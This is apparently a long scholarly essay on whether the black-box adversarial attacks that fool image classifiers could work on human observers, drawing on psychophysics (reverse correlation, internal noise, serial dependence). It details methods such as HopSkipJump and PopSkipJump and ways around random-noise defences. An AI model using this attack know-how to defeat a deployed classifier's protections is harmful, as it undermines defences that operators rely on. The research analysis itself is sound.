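Most experimenters reduce the number of trials they need by shrinking the space of possible images. *Classification images* (Murray, 2011) reviews the method's first fifteen years in vision research and lists prior assumptions that reduce the number of dimensions as one of the key developments. According to *A data-driven, hyper-realistic method for visualizing individual mental representations of faces*, experiments with noise alone typically took thousands of trials per person, and putting a blurred face underneath cut that to several hundred. In *An efficient technique for revealing visual search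 strategies with classification images*, Tavassoli, van der Linde and colleagues tracked the eyes of three people searching for simple shapes in a grid of noise patches, and needed as few as 200 trials to see which features the searchers used.

Adding trials can soon bring much smaller gains. *Reverse-correlating mental representations of sex-typed bodies* tested whether viewers could tell maps of a "female" body from maps of a "not female" one. The odds ratio, which would be 1 if they were guessing, was 3.5 for maps made from 100 trials, 7.0 for 300, 7.6 for 500 and 8.5 for 700.

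A map built from variations on a body is enough for a psychologist who wants to know what people have in mind, but not for an attacker, because it can only look like a body. If people were vulnerable to some meaningless pattern of fine speckles, as networks are, the experiment would miss it because the pattern would lie outside the restricted space. The restriction makes the measurement feasible, but it also favours the representation explanation from the start.

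### What happens when the observer is not linear

A weighted sum cannot fully describe how people respond. Ahumada's early listeners gave different weights to the same frequencies depending on whether a tone was present, which no single set of weights can produce. A map can also miss a feature completely. If an observer says "yes" to a stripe whether it is light on dark or dark on light, every noise pattern gets the same answer as its negative, so the averages cancel and the map is blank. Murray covers methods that analyze pairs of pixels to catch cases like this, but even a 50 × 50 image has more than three million pairs.

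If an observer's chance of saying "yes" varies smoothly with the image, the map is proportional to the average of the gradients at all the noisy images the observer saw. This average is different from the gradient at the original picture, and in many dimensions the noisy images are far from the original. If every value of a 224 by 224 colour photograph gets noise with a standard deviation of 10% of the brightness range, practically every noisy version lies at an L2 distance of about 39 from the photograph. HopSkipJump avoids this problem by using very small perturbations. But with a person, the noise has to be strong enough to change answers despite their internal noise.

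Averaging over many images tends to cancel the parts of the gradient that are specific to one photograph and leave the part that all the images share. Borji and Lin (2019), in *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks*, ran the human experiment on networks. They showed a million patches of static to a small network that read handwritten digits with 99.2% accuracy, and averaged the patches that it assigned to each digit. The averages for 0 to 7 were easy to recognize, and some digits began to appear after only 10,000 patches.

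Ordinary digit networks are easy to fool along the gradient, so a map that looks sensible to people doesn't show robustness. The S in the static and the widened eyes are therefore weaker evidence for the representation explanation than they seem. They show what a person's gradients have in common over thousands of noisy images, but an attacker would look for the part that averaging removes.

Random noise is also a poor way to study most categories, because an observer may never choose them. When Borji and Lin gave a million noise patterns to ResNet-152, an ImageNet network, it assigned none of them to 564 of the 1,000 classes. The patterns were only 32 by 32 pixels, much smaller than the photographs the network was trained on, which may have made this worse. But the same problem arises when a person looks at noisy pictures of bananas and never answers "crocodile", since there are no "crocodile"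 responses whose noise patterns can be averaged.

### Searching with people in the loop

In reverse correlation, the experimenter can draw all the noise before the first trial, whereas adaptive methods use each answer to choose the next stimulus. In Markov chain Monte Carlo with people, the person sees the current stimulus and a random variation on it in each trial, and picks the better example of some category, such as "a happy face". The chosen stimulus becomes the current one for the next trial. If people choose each option with a probability proportional to how well it fits the category, the chain eventually visits every stimulus in proportion to its fit.

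The procedure is very similar to the Boundary Attack, except that it doesn't move back towards an original photograph. The chain moves among good examples of the category, which may look nothing like the starting picture. An attacker could bias the chain towards the original, but it would then no longer sample the category itself.

Gibbs sampling with people gets more information from each trial by replacing the choice with a slider. In *Gibbs Sampling with People*, Harrison and colleagues (2020) give the participant a slider that changes one dimension of the stimulus while the others stay fixed. The participant moves it until, for example, a sound is as pleasant as possible or a fruit looks most like a strawberry. The next step varies another dimension. *Recovering Mental Representations from Large Language Models with Markov Chain Monte Carlo* (2024) explains that the method samples correctly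 from the category if people choose each slider position with the probability the category assigns to it, given the current values of the other dimensions. People's actual settings are noisier than an attacker would like. Harrison and colleagues can reduce the noise by collecting several settings for the same step and passing their peak or average to the next, but this multiplies the number of trials.

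*Using Natural Language and Program Abstractions to Instill Human Inductive Biases* (2022) used 4 × 4 boards of red or blue tiles. Each participant saw a board with one tile covered and chose the colour that would make the board fit a very simple rule. A new participant then saw the completed board with a different tile covered, and the board became one sample after all 16 tiles had been covered in turn. This method spares each participant a long session, but the result describes a group, while an attacker would want one person's decision boundary.

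The number of dimensions limits these methods even more than it limits reverse correlation, where each answer gives information about every pixel. At three seconds a step, one pass takes 48 seconds for 16 tiles, 50 minutes for 1,000 dimensions, and about 125 hours for the 150,528 values of a colour photograph. Sliders could still be useful once an attacker has a promising direction from another source. A participant could slide along it to the point where the picture changes identity, which would replace a series of yes-or-no questions.

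### Adding a map back to the picture

Borji and Lin used these maps as perturbations against their digit network, relying only on its final labels. When they blended 80% of a digit with 20% of the map for another digit, the network gave the label they wanted 21% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. That is a weak attack for a million queries on an image of 784 pixels. The network had labeled most of the noise as an 8, which left fewer samples for the other maps, but averaging over images probably weakened the attack more.

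The best-known target in experiments with people is the Mona Lisa. Skog and colleagues describe a 2004 experiment by Kontsevich and Tyler in which 12 observers each completed 100 to 120 trials, judging her as happy or sad with noise added to the image. Adding the maps made from their responses to the painting turned her mouth up or down.

Skog and colleagues tested their maps on 101 new people, who divided 100 points among six emotions and "neutral". They compared a face with the map added to the same face with random noise at the same contrast, which is the comparison an attacker would want. The neutral face got more points for surprise with the map than with the noise, so a pattern estimated from seven people also worked on others. But the maps gave only loose control over the outcome. The neutral face also looked more afraid, and the full map made for the Mona Lisa had no significant effect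 on surprise but made her look happier. The neutral face with the map also looked less surprised than a photograph of the same woman acting surprised.

None of this is an adversarial example in the sense of the crocodile conjecture, which allows each value to change by only one percent. The map had a contrast of 25% on a face shown at 40%. It also worked by visibly widening the eyes, so someone who then reports surprise is describing the altered picture correctly. The representation explanation predicts this, but the access explanation is also consistent with it for a change this large.

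It would be more interesting to know how far the contrast could drop before the effect disappeared, because a linear observer would be extremely sensitive to the map. With the best-case cosine of 0.59 and 16,384 pixels, the map should shift the decision about 76 times as far as typical random noise of the same strength. The noise in the first experiment, at 65% contrast, was enough to change participants' answers from trial to trial, so the map should be able to change them at less than 1% contrast. At 25%, it should shift the decision about 29 times as far as that noise did.

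The raters' response seems weaker than a push of that size should produce, which may mean that people don't add up faint evidence across a whole image the way a linear classifier does. But the participants had judged thousands of nearly identical faces and may have learned to answer "likely" at the slightest hint. If so, even 29 times a slight hint could fall short of acted surprise. The map was also worse than the best case because it came from seven people with different templates and some internal noise.

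An easy direct test would be to have the original participants judge the same face again, in the same noise, with the map added at 1% contrast on half the trials. A clear shift in their answers would show that a change within an adversarial budget can move human judgements, though only for a face already close to the border between neutral and surprised.

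## Noisy answers and what they cost an attacker

Because of internal noise, one answer rarely shows whether a change to an image has moved a person's judgement. In a typical experiment with a faint target in visual noise, someone who goes through the same trials twice gives the same answer on only about three in four of them, when random key presses would match on half. Psychologists can measure this inconsistency and use it to estimate roughly how many extra answers an attacker would need.

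### Showing the same trials twice

In the double-pass method, the experimenter repeats a set of trials, usually in a new order and without telling the observer. In *The empirical characteristics of human pattern vision defy theoretically-driven expectations*, for example, the last 25 trials of each 50-trial block repeated the first 25 in shuffled order. The experimenter then compares the observer's agreement (how often the two answers to the same trial match) with their accuracy.

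Agreement between the two passes is informative only alongside accuracy, since anyone answers an easy task consistently. Suppose an observer is right on 75% of trials. If the errors fall on trials at random, the two answers will match 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of the time. If every error comes from the noise on the screen, which is identical in both passes, they will match 100% of the time, and real observers fall between these two cases.

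The usual model for estimating noise from the two percentages assumes that each stimulus contributes a fixed quantity to the decision and that the observer adds a new random quantity each time. The answer depends on whether the sum is above zero. Two measurements are enough to fit the model because it has two unknowns, the strength of the target and the size of the random quantity. Researchers express this internal noise as a multiple of the variation caused by the noise on the screen, so a value of 1 means the two are equal.

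In the classic estimate, from 1988, Burgess and Colborne could explain their data only by assuming a noise source that grew with the noise on the screen and was about 0.6 to 0.8 times as large (reported in Lu and Dosher, 1999). More than 400 later estimates, from 40 people doing a wide range of visual and auditory tasks, average about 1.35 and vary a great deal. The difference comes mostly from the tasks, because simple static targets still give about 0.8 while natural scenes give about 1.35.

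Natural images don't always make people less predictable. In *How distinct sources of nuisance variability in natural images and scenes*, three observers, two of them authors, each gave 20,000 answers about depth in small patches of real scenes. That is as many as the longest HopSkipJump runs used on ResNet-50. White and Burge (2024), in an earlier version of the study, *Sources of uncertainty in human stereo-depth perception in natural images and scenes*, found that the more natural the patches were, the more the errors came from the patches and the less from internal noise. The same patches also misled different people.

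An attacker could also pick a volunteer who answers consistently, because internal noise varies between people. Reynoso, Freed and colleagues (2026), in *Inconsistent orientation discrimination indicates elevated internal noise in schizophrenia*, found more of it in people with schizophrenia. Ng, Pham and colleagues, in *Internal noise may not be so internal*, argue that researchers have overestimated neural noise by overlooking the small focusing errors present in every eye.

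### Noise, lapses and bias

The double-pass method combines everything that makes two answers differ, including unreliable neurons and brief disruptions such as a sneeze. An attacker would want to separate these causes because they need different remedies.

Sensory noise matters only near the border between two answers. An observer with noisy neurons may waver over an image halfway between a cat and a dog, but not over a clear photograph of a cat. An attacker can reduce the effect of the noise by making larger changes to the image.

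Lapses are errors that have nothing to do with the image, such as a blink at the wrong moment or a slip of the finger. They occur on the clear photograph too, so an experimenter can estimate their rate by mixing in pictures that nobody would misread. Making larger changes to the image doesn't reduce them.

The criterion is the amount of evidence a person needs before answering "cat". A strong bias toward one answer makes responses more consistent, but someone who presses "cat" every time gives no information about the image. Experimenters therefore have to account for bias before interpreting agreement. *Listeners' perceptions of the certainty and honesty of a speaker* estimates bias from how often listeners preferred the first of two sounds, and *Object segmentation controls image reconstruction from natural scenes* makes a similar correction for a yes-or-no task. A constant bias only shifts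 the border between images a person calls "cat" and those they don't. A criterion that fluctuates from trial to trial acts like extra sensory noise. One that drifts over an hour is worse for an attacker, and a double-pass block of 50 or 100 trials is too short to reveal the drift.

People may also randomize their answers, deliberately or by habit. *Posterior Probability Matching and Human Perceptual Decision Making* compares observers who always pick the likelier answer with observers who pick each answer with a probability equal to its chance of being right. If the evidence makes "cat" 70% likely, the second kind of observer will give the same answer twice only 58% of the time, even with perfectly reliable neurons.

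### What a few false answers do to an attack

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues considered several sources of unreliable answers, including "noisy human answers", and tested how well decision-based attacks cope with them. They attacked a small network that classifies handwritten digits from the MNIST collection, and replaced a random 5% or 10% of its answers with a different digit. The table shows the median perturbation (the L2 norm, adjusted for image size) and, in brackets, the median number of queries. Their own attack, PopSkipJump, is a version of HopSkipJump for noisy targets.

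| Answers replaced | HopSkipJump | HopSkipJump, majority of three answers | PopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.006 (12,844) | 0.005 (38,532) | 0.006 (14,270) |
| 5% | 0.022 (13,333) | 0.007 (42,009) | 0.006 (17,856) |
| 10% | 0.036 (13,108) | 0.013 (40,813) | 0.006 (17,931) |

When one answer in twenty was false, HopSkipJump's perturbations were almost four times as large. The Boundary Attack's median perturbation grew more than thirtyfold, and taking the majority of three answers didn't help.

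HopSkipJump is vulnerable to false answers because its binary search for the border never returns to a half it has discarded. If each of 26 answers has an independent 5% chance of being false, there is a 74% chance that at least one is false. An early mistake can leave the attacker far from the border, where small changes to the image all get the same answer and the gradient estimate is worthless.

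Taking the majority of three answers per image cuts a 5% error rate to 0.7%. But the attacker then needs three answers for every image, including the many nudged images whose individual answers hardly matter.

### Finding the border by its psychometric function

PopSkipJump doesn't assume that the answer changes abruptly at the border. At position x along the line between the two images, the probability of the original label is

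p(x) = ε + (1 − 2ε) · σ(s(x − z)),

where σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The border, z, is the point where the original label and all other answers together are equally likely. The steepness, s, is high if the answers change abruptly and low if they change gradually. The error rate, ε, is the chance of a false answer even far from the border.

Psychologists call a curve like this a psychometric function. It plots the probability of an answer against the strength of a stimulus, and internal noise makes it a slope instead of a step. In their terms, z includes any constant bias, s reflects sensory noise, and ε is the lapse rate. PopSkipJump therefore fits the same three quantities that a vision scientist would want to know about an observer. The curve also suits networks that choose answers at random according to their confidence in each label. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues plotted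 the probabilities along the search line for two images, found S-shapes in both, and got similar plots for almost every other image they tried.

The search for z works as follows.

1. Start with every combination of z, s and ε equally likely.
2. Calculate, for each position on the line, how much an answer there would be expected to reveal about the three unknowns, and query the most informative position.
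3. Use Bayes' rule to raise the probability of the combinations that predicted the answer and lower the others. A surprising answer shifts the estimate without ruling anything out, so later answers can correct it.
4. Every ten queries or so, calculate how many nudges the next gradient estimate would need. Stop when ten more answers about the border would save no more than ten nudges.

The attacker then moves to the estimated border and makes enough nudges to match HopSkipJump's accuracy on a noise-free target. The nudges take at least 100 times as many queries as the search, so locating the border reliably adds little to the total. If the target were a person, the calculation between trials would be no obstacle, since a computer can easily finish it in the seconds before the next picture.

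Noise raised the number of queries needed but hardly changed the size of the final perturbations. In tests where the network's answers were drawn at random according to its confidences, PopSkipJump found perturbations about as small as those from white-box attacks, which used the true gradient and so were unaffected by noise.

### The price in extra answers

A false answer hurts the attacker more than a missing one because it cancels a true one. If a random 25% of answers are reversed, out of 100 answers 75 point the right way and 25 the wrong way, which leaves a net 50. The signal along the gradient is half as strong, while the random error in all the other directions is as large as before. Since that error shrinks only with the square root of the number of answers, the attacker needs four times as many. Reversing answers at rate ε multiplies the number needed by 1/(1 − 2ε)². The reversals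 have the same effect as multiplying α by 1 − 2ε in the noise-free formula for the cosine.

When 10% of answers were replaced, the rule would predict 1.56 times as many queries, but PopSkipJump needed only 1.26 times as many. This is probably because MNIST has ten digits and the attack accepted any wrong one. When the experimenters replaced a wrong digit at random, the new one was usually wrong too, so the attacker lost nothing. A person choosing between "cat" and "dog" has only one wrong answer to give, so the attacker would not have this advantage.

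If all of a person's inconsistency came from random reversals, the experimenter could use the double-pass agreement, A, to calculate how many more answers an attacker would need, because (1 − 2ε)² equals 2A − 1. An agreement of 75% would double the number of answers needed.

With sensory noise, the attacker instead needs 1 + ρ² times as many answers, where ρ is the ratio of the internal noise to the effect of the attacker's nudges on the decision. The table applies both rules to a gradient estimate that would take 1,000 noise-free answers, or 50 minutes at three seconds each.

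| Source of error | Answers needed | Time without breaks |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of answers reversed | 1,230 | 1 hour |
| 10% reversed | 1,560 | 1 hour 20 minutes |
| 25% reversed | 4,000 | 3 hours 20 minutes |
| 40% reversed | 25,000 | 21 hours |
| Internal noise 0.7 times the effect of the nudges | 1,490 | 1 hour 15 minutes |
| Internal noise 1.35 times | 2,820 | 2 hours 20 minutes |
| Internal noise 4 times | 17,000 | 14 hours |
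| Internal noise 40 times | 1.6 million | 1,330 hours |

At the levels double-pass experiments typically find, human inconsistency means an attacker needs two or three times as many answers. That is inconvenient, but it wouldn't protect anyone from a determined experimenter.

But those experiments used noise that was easy to see. Burgess and Colborne found that part of a person's internal noise grows with the noise on the screen. The rest is fixed, and it matters more as the nudges get smaller. Once it dominates, nudges a tenth as large require a hundred times as many answers, because the psychometric slope is shallow and a small nudge barely changes the odds of either answer.

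Simon-Gabriel and colleagues had the same problem with networks. HopSkipJump's original nudges would have required far too many queries on a noisy target, so they made the nudges about 200 times larger for MNIST and 1,700 times larger for small colour photographs. Even then, an attack at high noise levels could take a million queries, and the nudges cannot grow without limit because the border curves. Attacks on people may face a further difficulty because, as Vilidaite and Baker point out, white noise can suppress the neural response to a signal as well as add variation to it.

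An attacker targeting a person would therefore do best to measure the gradient with clearly visible nudges, even if the final perturbation has to be tiny. It is an open question whether a gradient measured that way is still accurate within a one-percent budget, and this probably matters more than the factor of two or three.

### Randomness as a defence for networks

Some engineers have made networks noisy on purpose. Byun, Go and Kim (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise*, add a little random noise to every image before the network processes it. When the noise had a standard deviation of 1% of the brightness range, ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 76.1% to 75.5%. Ordinary photographs are far enough from the border that the noise rarely changes the network's answer, but a decision-based attack makes most of its queries right next to the border.

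They also argue that repeating queries can't fully undo the noise. Their simplest example is a function that squares every value of an image and adds up the results. For a completely black image, the answer is 0. With noise of 1% on each of 150,528 values, the average answer is about 15, however many times the attacker asks. The mathematics is right, but the attacker doesn't need to recover the noise-free network. The attacker only has to fool the noisy network that is in use, and repeated queries show how that network behaves. The same is true of people, because no noise-free version of a person exists.

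Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, found that the protection depends on the size of the defender's noise relative to the attacker's nudges. Noise of 1% gave almost no protection against one gradient-estimating attack when the nudges were also 1%. When the noise was 2% and the nudges 0.1%, the attack failed on 48% of small photographs. Repeating each query ten times, with a query limit ten times as large, reduced the failures to 34% but raised the average number of queries per success from 1,448 to 5,763. These were score-based attacks, which get more information from each query than an attack on a person could.

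Simon-Gabriel and colleagues judged randomness a weaker defence than Qin and colleagues did. They tested PopSkipJump against noise added to the image, random cropping and resizing, and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network. With these defences in place, PopSkipJump found perturbations as small as those HopSkipJump found on the undefended network. The two results are compatible because Qin and colleagues limited the number of queries, while PopSkipJump uses large nudges and as many queries as it needs. Random noise slows an attack, so its value as a defence depends on how long the attacker can keep going.

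Recent results with a tight query limit show that noise protects unevenly. Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, gave score-based attackers 1,000 queries per image. The Square attack changes square patches at random and keeps the changes that help. With an L-infinity budget of 0.05, it fooled an undefended network on 99.4% of small photographs. Noise on the input reduced this to 80.5%, and noise on the output to 64.1%. With an L2 budget of 1, input noise reduced the attack's success much more, from 87.8% to 24.9%. The L-infinity budget allows an L2 change up to 2.8 times as large on images of this size, which presumably left the attacker more room for error.

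Javeri and colleagues think noise is the wrong approach because an attacker can average it out. Their defence distorts the reported confidences in a fixed way that leads the attacker in the wrong direction. It reduced the Square attack's success under the L-infinity budget to 30.7%. But it never changes the top label, so it wouldn't affect an attacker who sees only that label.

### Noise that makes the representation sturdier

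In the psychometric function, ε and s determine how many answers an attacker needs, and z determines how far the image has to change. An attacker can overcome errors and a shallow slope by asking more often, but this does not move the border. If human borders turned out to lie very close to ordinary photographs, hidden only by noise, the access explanation would be right. But noise could also support the representation explanation, if a system that has to work with noisy parts ends up with borders further from those photographs.

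Dapello, Feather and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception*, argue that this happens. They studied a version of ResNet-50 whose first layers imitate the primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to process what the eyes see. The simulated neurons respond slightly differently each time, by an amount fitted to recordings from primates. They also built a network that recognizes spoken words and added random noise to its model of the inner ear.

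In the key experiment, Dapello and colleagues trained the speech network with noise, then switched the noise off and attacked it using its gradient. It was still much more robust than a network trained without noise. Since no randomness remained to interfere with the attack, training with noise must have changed what the network had learned. Switching the noise back on increased its robustness further, almost to that of a network trained on adversarial examples. But the attacker averaged only eight gradient samples at each step in that test, so some of the additional gain may have come from poor gradient estimates.

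Dapello and colleagues attribute the additional gain to an overlap between the network's responses to clean and altered images. A noisy network responds to a single clean image with a range of slightly different internal patterns. If a perturbation is small enough, the responses to the altered image fall within the same range, and later layers can't reliably tell the two apart. The researchers checked this by training a simple classifier to separate the clean responses from the altered ones. It did badly when the perturbations were small and better as they grew.

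Querying the network more often would not defeat this kind of protection. With enough queries, an attacker might detect that a perturbation slightly shifts the cloud of noisy responses, and could use that to find a better direction. But the network would still answer correctly most of the time until the shift became large.

More noise hides larger perturbations, but it also makes the clouds of different categories overlap, so accuracy on clean images falls. In the visual network, the comparison of whole categories covered perturbations of only 0.1% and 0.4% of the brightness range, less than half of what the crocodile conjecture allows. The protection also depends on the type of network, since in earlier work noise protected a standard first layer less than it protected one modelled on the visual cortex.

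Human brains develop with noisy neurons, so they may plausibly have gained some robustness in the same way. Nobody can repeat the key experiment on a person, however, because it would mean switching off the noise in their neurons. An experimenter can only average many answers to find the border, and this works only if the border doesn't move while the person answers.

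## Observers who change between trials

An attack that uses each answer to choose the next query relies on the target staying the same. HopSkipJump's border search, for example, works only if all its answers come from the same classifier. A network with fixed weights meets this condition. Even if its answers are random, the probability of each answer to a given image stays the same, so the attacker can average them. A person's probabilities change with the recent history of stimuli and responses. In *Quantifying the effect of intertrial dependence on perceptual decisions*, Fründ, Wichmann and Macke (2014) write this as P(r | s, h) ≠ P(r | s), where r is the response, s is the current stimulus and h is that history.

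### The pull of the last image and the push of older ones

In 2014, Fischer and Whitney showed people a series of tilted gratings and asked them to reproduce the tilt of each one. The answers were biased towards the tilt of the previous grating, most strongly when the two tilts were fairly similar. Researchers have since found this serial dependence in judgements of number, faces, body size, art and smells. In their meta-analysis, *Serial dependence in visual perception*, Manassi, Murai and Whitney (2023) found a median bias of 2.2° towards the previous tilt across 22 studies. Across all kinds of images, the bias faded over 12 to 20 seconds, or three to five trials.

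Older images have the opposite effect. Fritsche, Spaak and de Lange (2020), in *A Bayesian and efficient observer model*, had 23 people reproduce randomly tilted gratings and compared each answer with the 40 gratings before it. The previous grating, shown about five seconds earlier, attracted the answer toward its own tilt by up to 1.66°. The grating four trials back repelled it by up to 1.07°, and some repulsion lasted about two minutes. This looks like sensory adaptation, in which seeing one thing makes the next look less like it. The repulsion was about twice as strong when the gratings appeared in the same place, which suggests it arises early in vision. In another experiment, people compared two gratings on the screen at the same time, so memory mattered less. The attraction disappeared, but the repulsion remained, with a half-life of about 50 seconds.

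Researchers disagree about whether the attraction changes what people see or only what they decide. Cicchini, Mikellidou and Burr (2024), in *Serial Dependence in Perception*, argue that it changes what people see. They point out that in Fischer and Whitney's experiment the attraction was just as strong after trials on which observers gave no response. They also cite a 2021 reverse-correlation experiment in which Murai and Whitney showed people a clear tilted grating and then asked them to detect a faint one in noise. The classification image contained a trace of the first grating, although nobody had to judge its tilt. By contrast, *Laws of concatenated perception* attributes the attraction to past decisions and finds that past stimuli repel. *Reactivation of previous decisions repulsively biases sensory encoding but attractively biases decision-making* reports a similar result.

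The dispute matters to an attacker. If past decisions cause the pull, the attacker could weaken it by mixing in pictures that require no response. If the pull instead acts on vision, a gradient measured on one picture may partly reflect the previous picture.

An attacker's queries are nearly identical, and the pull is strongest, relative to the difference between two images, when they differ only slightly. The curve Fritsche and colleagues fitted implies that when two tilts are almost equal, the answer moves about 15% of the way towards the previous tilt. If the same were true of nudged photographs, a person would respond to a blend of 85% of the current nudge and 15% of the last. Since the nudges are random and unrelated, the 15% would act as noise, and the attacker would need only about 3% more answers.

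The cost could be higher. Cicchini and colleagues give a formula for how an ideal observer would weight the previous stimulus:

weight = σ²(current) / (σ²(previous) + σ²(current) + d²),

where σ² is the variance of each impression and d is the difference between the stimuli. For two equally clear and nearly identical images the weight is one half, which would double the number of answers needed.

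In a gradual attack, the earlier images may also affect how a person sees the later ones. Cicchini and colleagues describe an experiment by Manassi and Whitney with a 30-second video of a person slowly getting younger. The child in the last frame looked older after the video than when shown alone. Similarly, someone who watches an attack move gradually from a crocodile towards a photograph of bananas might still answer "crocodile" to a picture that anyone else would call bananas. The image would then work only at the end of that sequence, so the attacker should test it on someone who has not seen the rest.

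Adaptation would also build up, because the person keeps looking at versions of one photograph. With a half-life of 50 seconds and a picture every three seconds, it would level off at about 25 times the effect of a single exposure, if the effects of exposures simply add up. After four minutes it would be within a few percent of that level, and a nearly constant bias is easy to work with. But the attacker would be measuring the gradient of an adapted observer, so the resulting picture might not fool people who hadn't adapted.

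### What people learn and cannot unlearn

With practice, people get better at telling similar stimuli apart, which psychologists call perceptual learning. It can take a long time. In a tone-detection experiment that Fründ and colleagues reanalysed, each listener completed 25 to 33 sessions, and the experimenters used the first 7 to 12 only for training. An attack lasting an hour or less would end before such training did. Learning can help the attacker if the person's answers become more consistent. But it can also change which parts of the image the person relies on, and gradient estimates from the first session would then mislead the attacker in the fifth. An attacker using momentum, as Xu and colleagues do, would have to discard old estimates sooner.

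Recognition can change in a single trial. Cicchini and colleagues give the example of a famous picture that looks like random black and white shapes until the viewer finds a Dalmatian in it. After that, the viewer sees the dog at once, even years later. The picture is the same, but the viewer's classification of it has changed from "no dog" to "dog", and waiting will not reverse that change.

The order of the pictures matters because someone who has already seen the clean photograph of a dog will probably be harder to fool with altered versions. HopSkipJump starts with a picture very different from the photograph, so the attacker could begin without showing the clean version. But the pictures get clearer with every round, so the person will eventually recognize the dog.

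### When the last answer outweighs the picture

Observers' previous answers affect their decisions, as do previous images. Fründ and colleagues reanalysed 187,051 trials by 22 observers in four experiments on vision and hearing, all of which had passed the usual quality checks. They modelled each decision as the effect of the stimulus plus the effect of the last seven trials. The history effect was significant for 19 of the 22 people. On difficult trials, it accounted for an average of 13.7% of the combined variation from stimulus and history, and for 48.2% in one person. The model correctly predicted 56.5% of the answers on these trials from history alone, compared with 64.8% from the stimulus alone.

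An attacker could not simply look up a correction for the influence of earlier trials, because that influence varies. People in the brightness experiment tended to switch answers from one trial to the next, whereas listeners in the tone experiment tended to repeat them. *Stable perceptual phenotype of the magnitude of history biases* found large differences between individuals in how strongly earlier stimuli influenced them. *Quantifying effects of inattention on serial dependence in numerosity and orientation judgments* reports that even the direction of this influence can depend on the task, the quality of the evidence and the observer's available attention.

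Suppose that a photograph lies exactly on one person's border between "cat" and "dog", and that this person tends to repeat answers. After answering "cat", they have a 56.5% chance of answering "cat" again, and after "dog" a 43.5% chance. (This treats the average figure of Fründ and colleagues as if it came from the last answer alone.) The attacker has two nudges that are mirror images of each other. Without any influence of history, one would raise the chance of "cat" to 52% and the other would lower it to 48%. Adding the two influences on the log-odds scale, as in the model of Fründ and colleagues, gives these chances of a "cat" answer:

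| Previous answer | Nudge towards "cat" | Nudge towards "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| "Cat" | 58.5% | 54.5% |
| "Dog" | 45.5% | 41.5% |
| Either, equally often | 52.0% | 48.0% |

An attacker searching for the border between "cat" and "dog" shows a more dog-like picture after each "cat" answer and a more cat-like one after each "dog" answer. Pictures nudged towards "cat" then get 45.5% "cat" answers, and pictures nudged towards "dog" get 54.5% "cat" answers. The attacker concludes that the gradient points the opposite way, and more trials only increase confidence in this wrong conclusion.

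If the attacker chooses the nudges at random instead, each one follows both answers equally often, so history affects every trial but no longer favours one nudge. History still shrinks the difference between the two nudges, but by less than 2%, so the attacker needs only 3 or 4% more answers. This fits Fründ and colleagues' finding that correcting for history lowered their observers' thresholds by only 3%. The small size of the effect also explains how vision scientists have managed while mostly ignoring the problem. Of 54 relevant articles that two journals published in 2011, only one checked and corrected for it.

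The example uses a very weak nudge, with an effect about a twentieth as large as the person's internal noise. Measuring a gradient with nudges this weak would take about 400 times as many answers as with a noise-free observer, so a sensible attacker would use larger ones anyway. A nudge outweighs the influence of the previous answer once its effect exceeds about a sixth of the internal noise.

The attacker can easily randomize the nudges within one round by drawing them all in advance. The border search is harder to randomize because each query depends on the previous answer. The attacker could run several searches at once, on different photographs, and pick at random which one to continue. Asking for confidence ratings might increase the bias from earlier responses. In *History biases reveal novel dissociations between perceptual and metacognitive decision-making*, 37 people were biased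 towards their own last three responses even though the order was random, and the bias was stronger in their confidence ratings than in their choices.

### Drift that shuffling leaves in place

A person's criterion can also wander slowly without any help from the stimuli. Vloeberghs, Urai and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian hierarchical model of trial-to-trial fluctuations in decision criterion*, describe this wandering as

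criterion now = a × criterion on the last trial + a small random step.

When a is close to 1, the criterion can stay high or low for many trials. Vloeberghs and colleagues simulated 50 observers with 5,000 trials each, whose previous answers had no influence on their later ones. A standard analysis still showed that the observers tended to repeat their answers, because neighbouring trials shared a similar criterion. It also underestimated how well they could tell the stimuli apart. Some of the history effect that Fründ and colleagues measured may therefore be criterion drift. Vloeberghs and colleagues also cite recordings in which monkeys' hits and false alarms drifted together over several hours.

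Presenting the nudges in random order prevents the drift from systematically favouring one of them, but the image still ends up farther from the border. If the criterion drifts by one standard deviation of the internal noise, an even split of answers becomes 84 to 16, and each answer gives the attacker about 70% as much information about the gradient as it did before. After a drift of two standard deviations, it gives about 20% as much.

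The attacker can check for drift in the observer by mixing in the unaltered border image at random and searching for the border again when the answers to it stop splitting evenly. PopSkipJump's border search uses far fewer queries than its nudges, so even ten extra searches per round would add only about 10% to the total. The attacker can also show each nudge and its mirror image a few trials apart. Slow drift affects both answers in the same way, so it largely disappears from the difference between them. With a noisy observer, these pairs give about as much information as the same number of unrelated nudges.

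An attacker could also estimate the drift and subtract it. Vloeberghs and colleagues' method can reconstruct the criterion's path from as few as 500 trials per person by pooling data from several people. An earlier method had been tested only on data sets of 40,000 trials or more. None of these corrections is enough if learning has changed the person's weights, because then the gradient is different.

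### Waiting, mixing and replacing the observer

The simplest remedy is to wait. Corbett, Fischer and Whitney (2011), in *Facilitating Stable Representations*, asked people how many dots they saw in brief displays, and repeated each display between one and four trials later, or after a random number of trials. The further apart two estimates were, the more independent they were, and the more information they carried when combined. But waiting gets expensive quickly:

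| How the attacker collects 1,000 answers about one photograph | Time | What still changes the answers |
|---|---|---|
| One every 3 seconds | 50 minutes | everything |
| One every 20 seconds | 5 hours 30 minutes | adaptation, drift, learning, memory |
| One every 2 minutes | 33 hours | drift, learning, memory |
| One every 2 minutes, with 39 other photographs in between | 33 hours for all 40 | drift, learning, memory |
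| One from each of 1,000 people | a few seconds per person | differences between people |

Filling the gaps with other photographs should work if successive photographs look different enough. In the formula of Cicchini and colleagues, the weight of the previous stimulus falls towards zero as the difference between stimuli, d, grows. An attacker who wants to fool someone on any one of 40 photographs could then use the gaps to test the others and waste no time, although previous key presses might still bias responses slightly.

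Using a new person for every query removes all carryover, including learning and memory. This is practical, at least for simple questions. Manassi and colleagues mention a study that tested thousands of people on one trial each. The nudges in one round don't depend on one another, so hundreds of people could answer at once.

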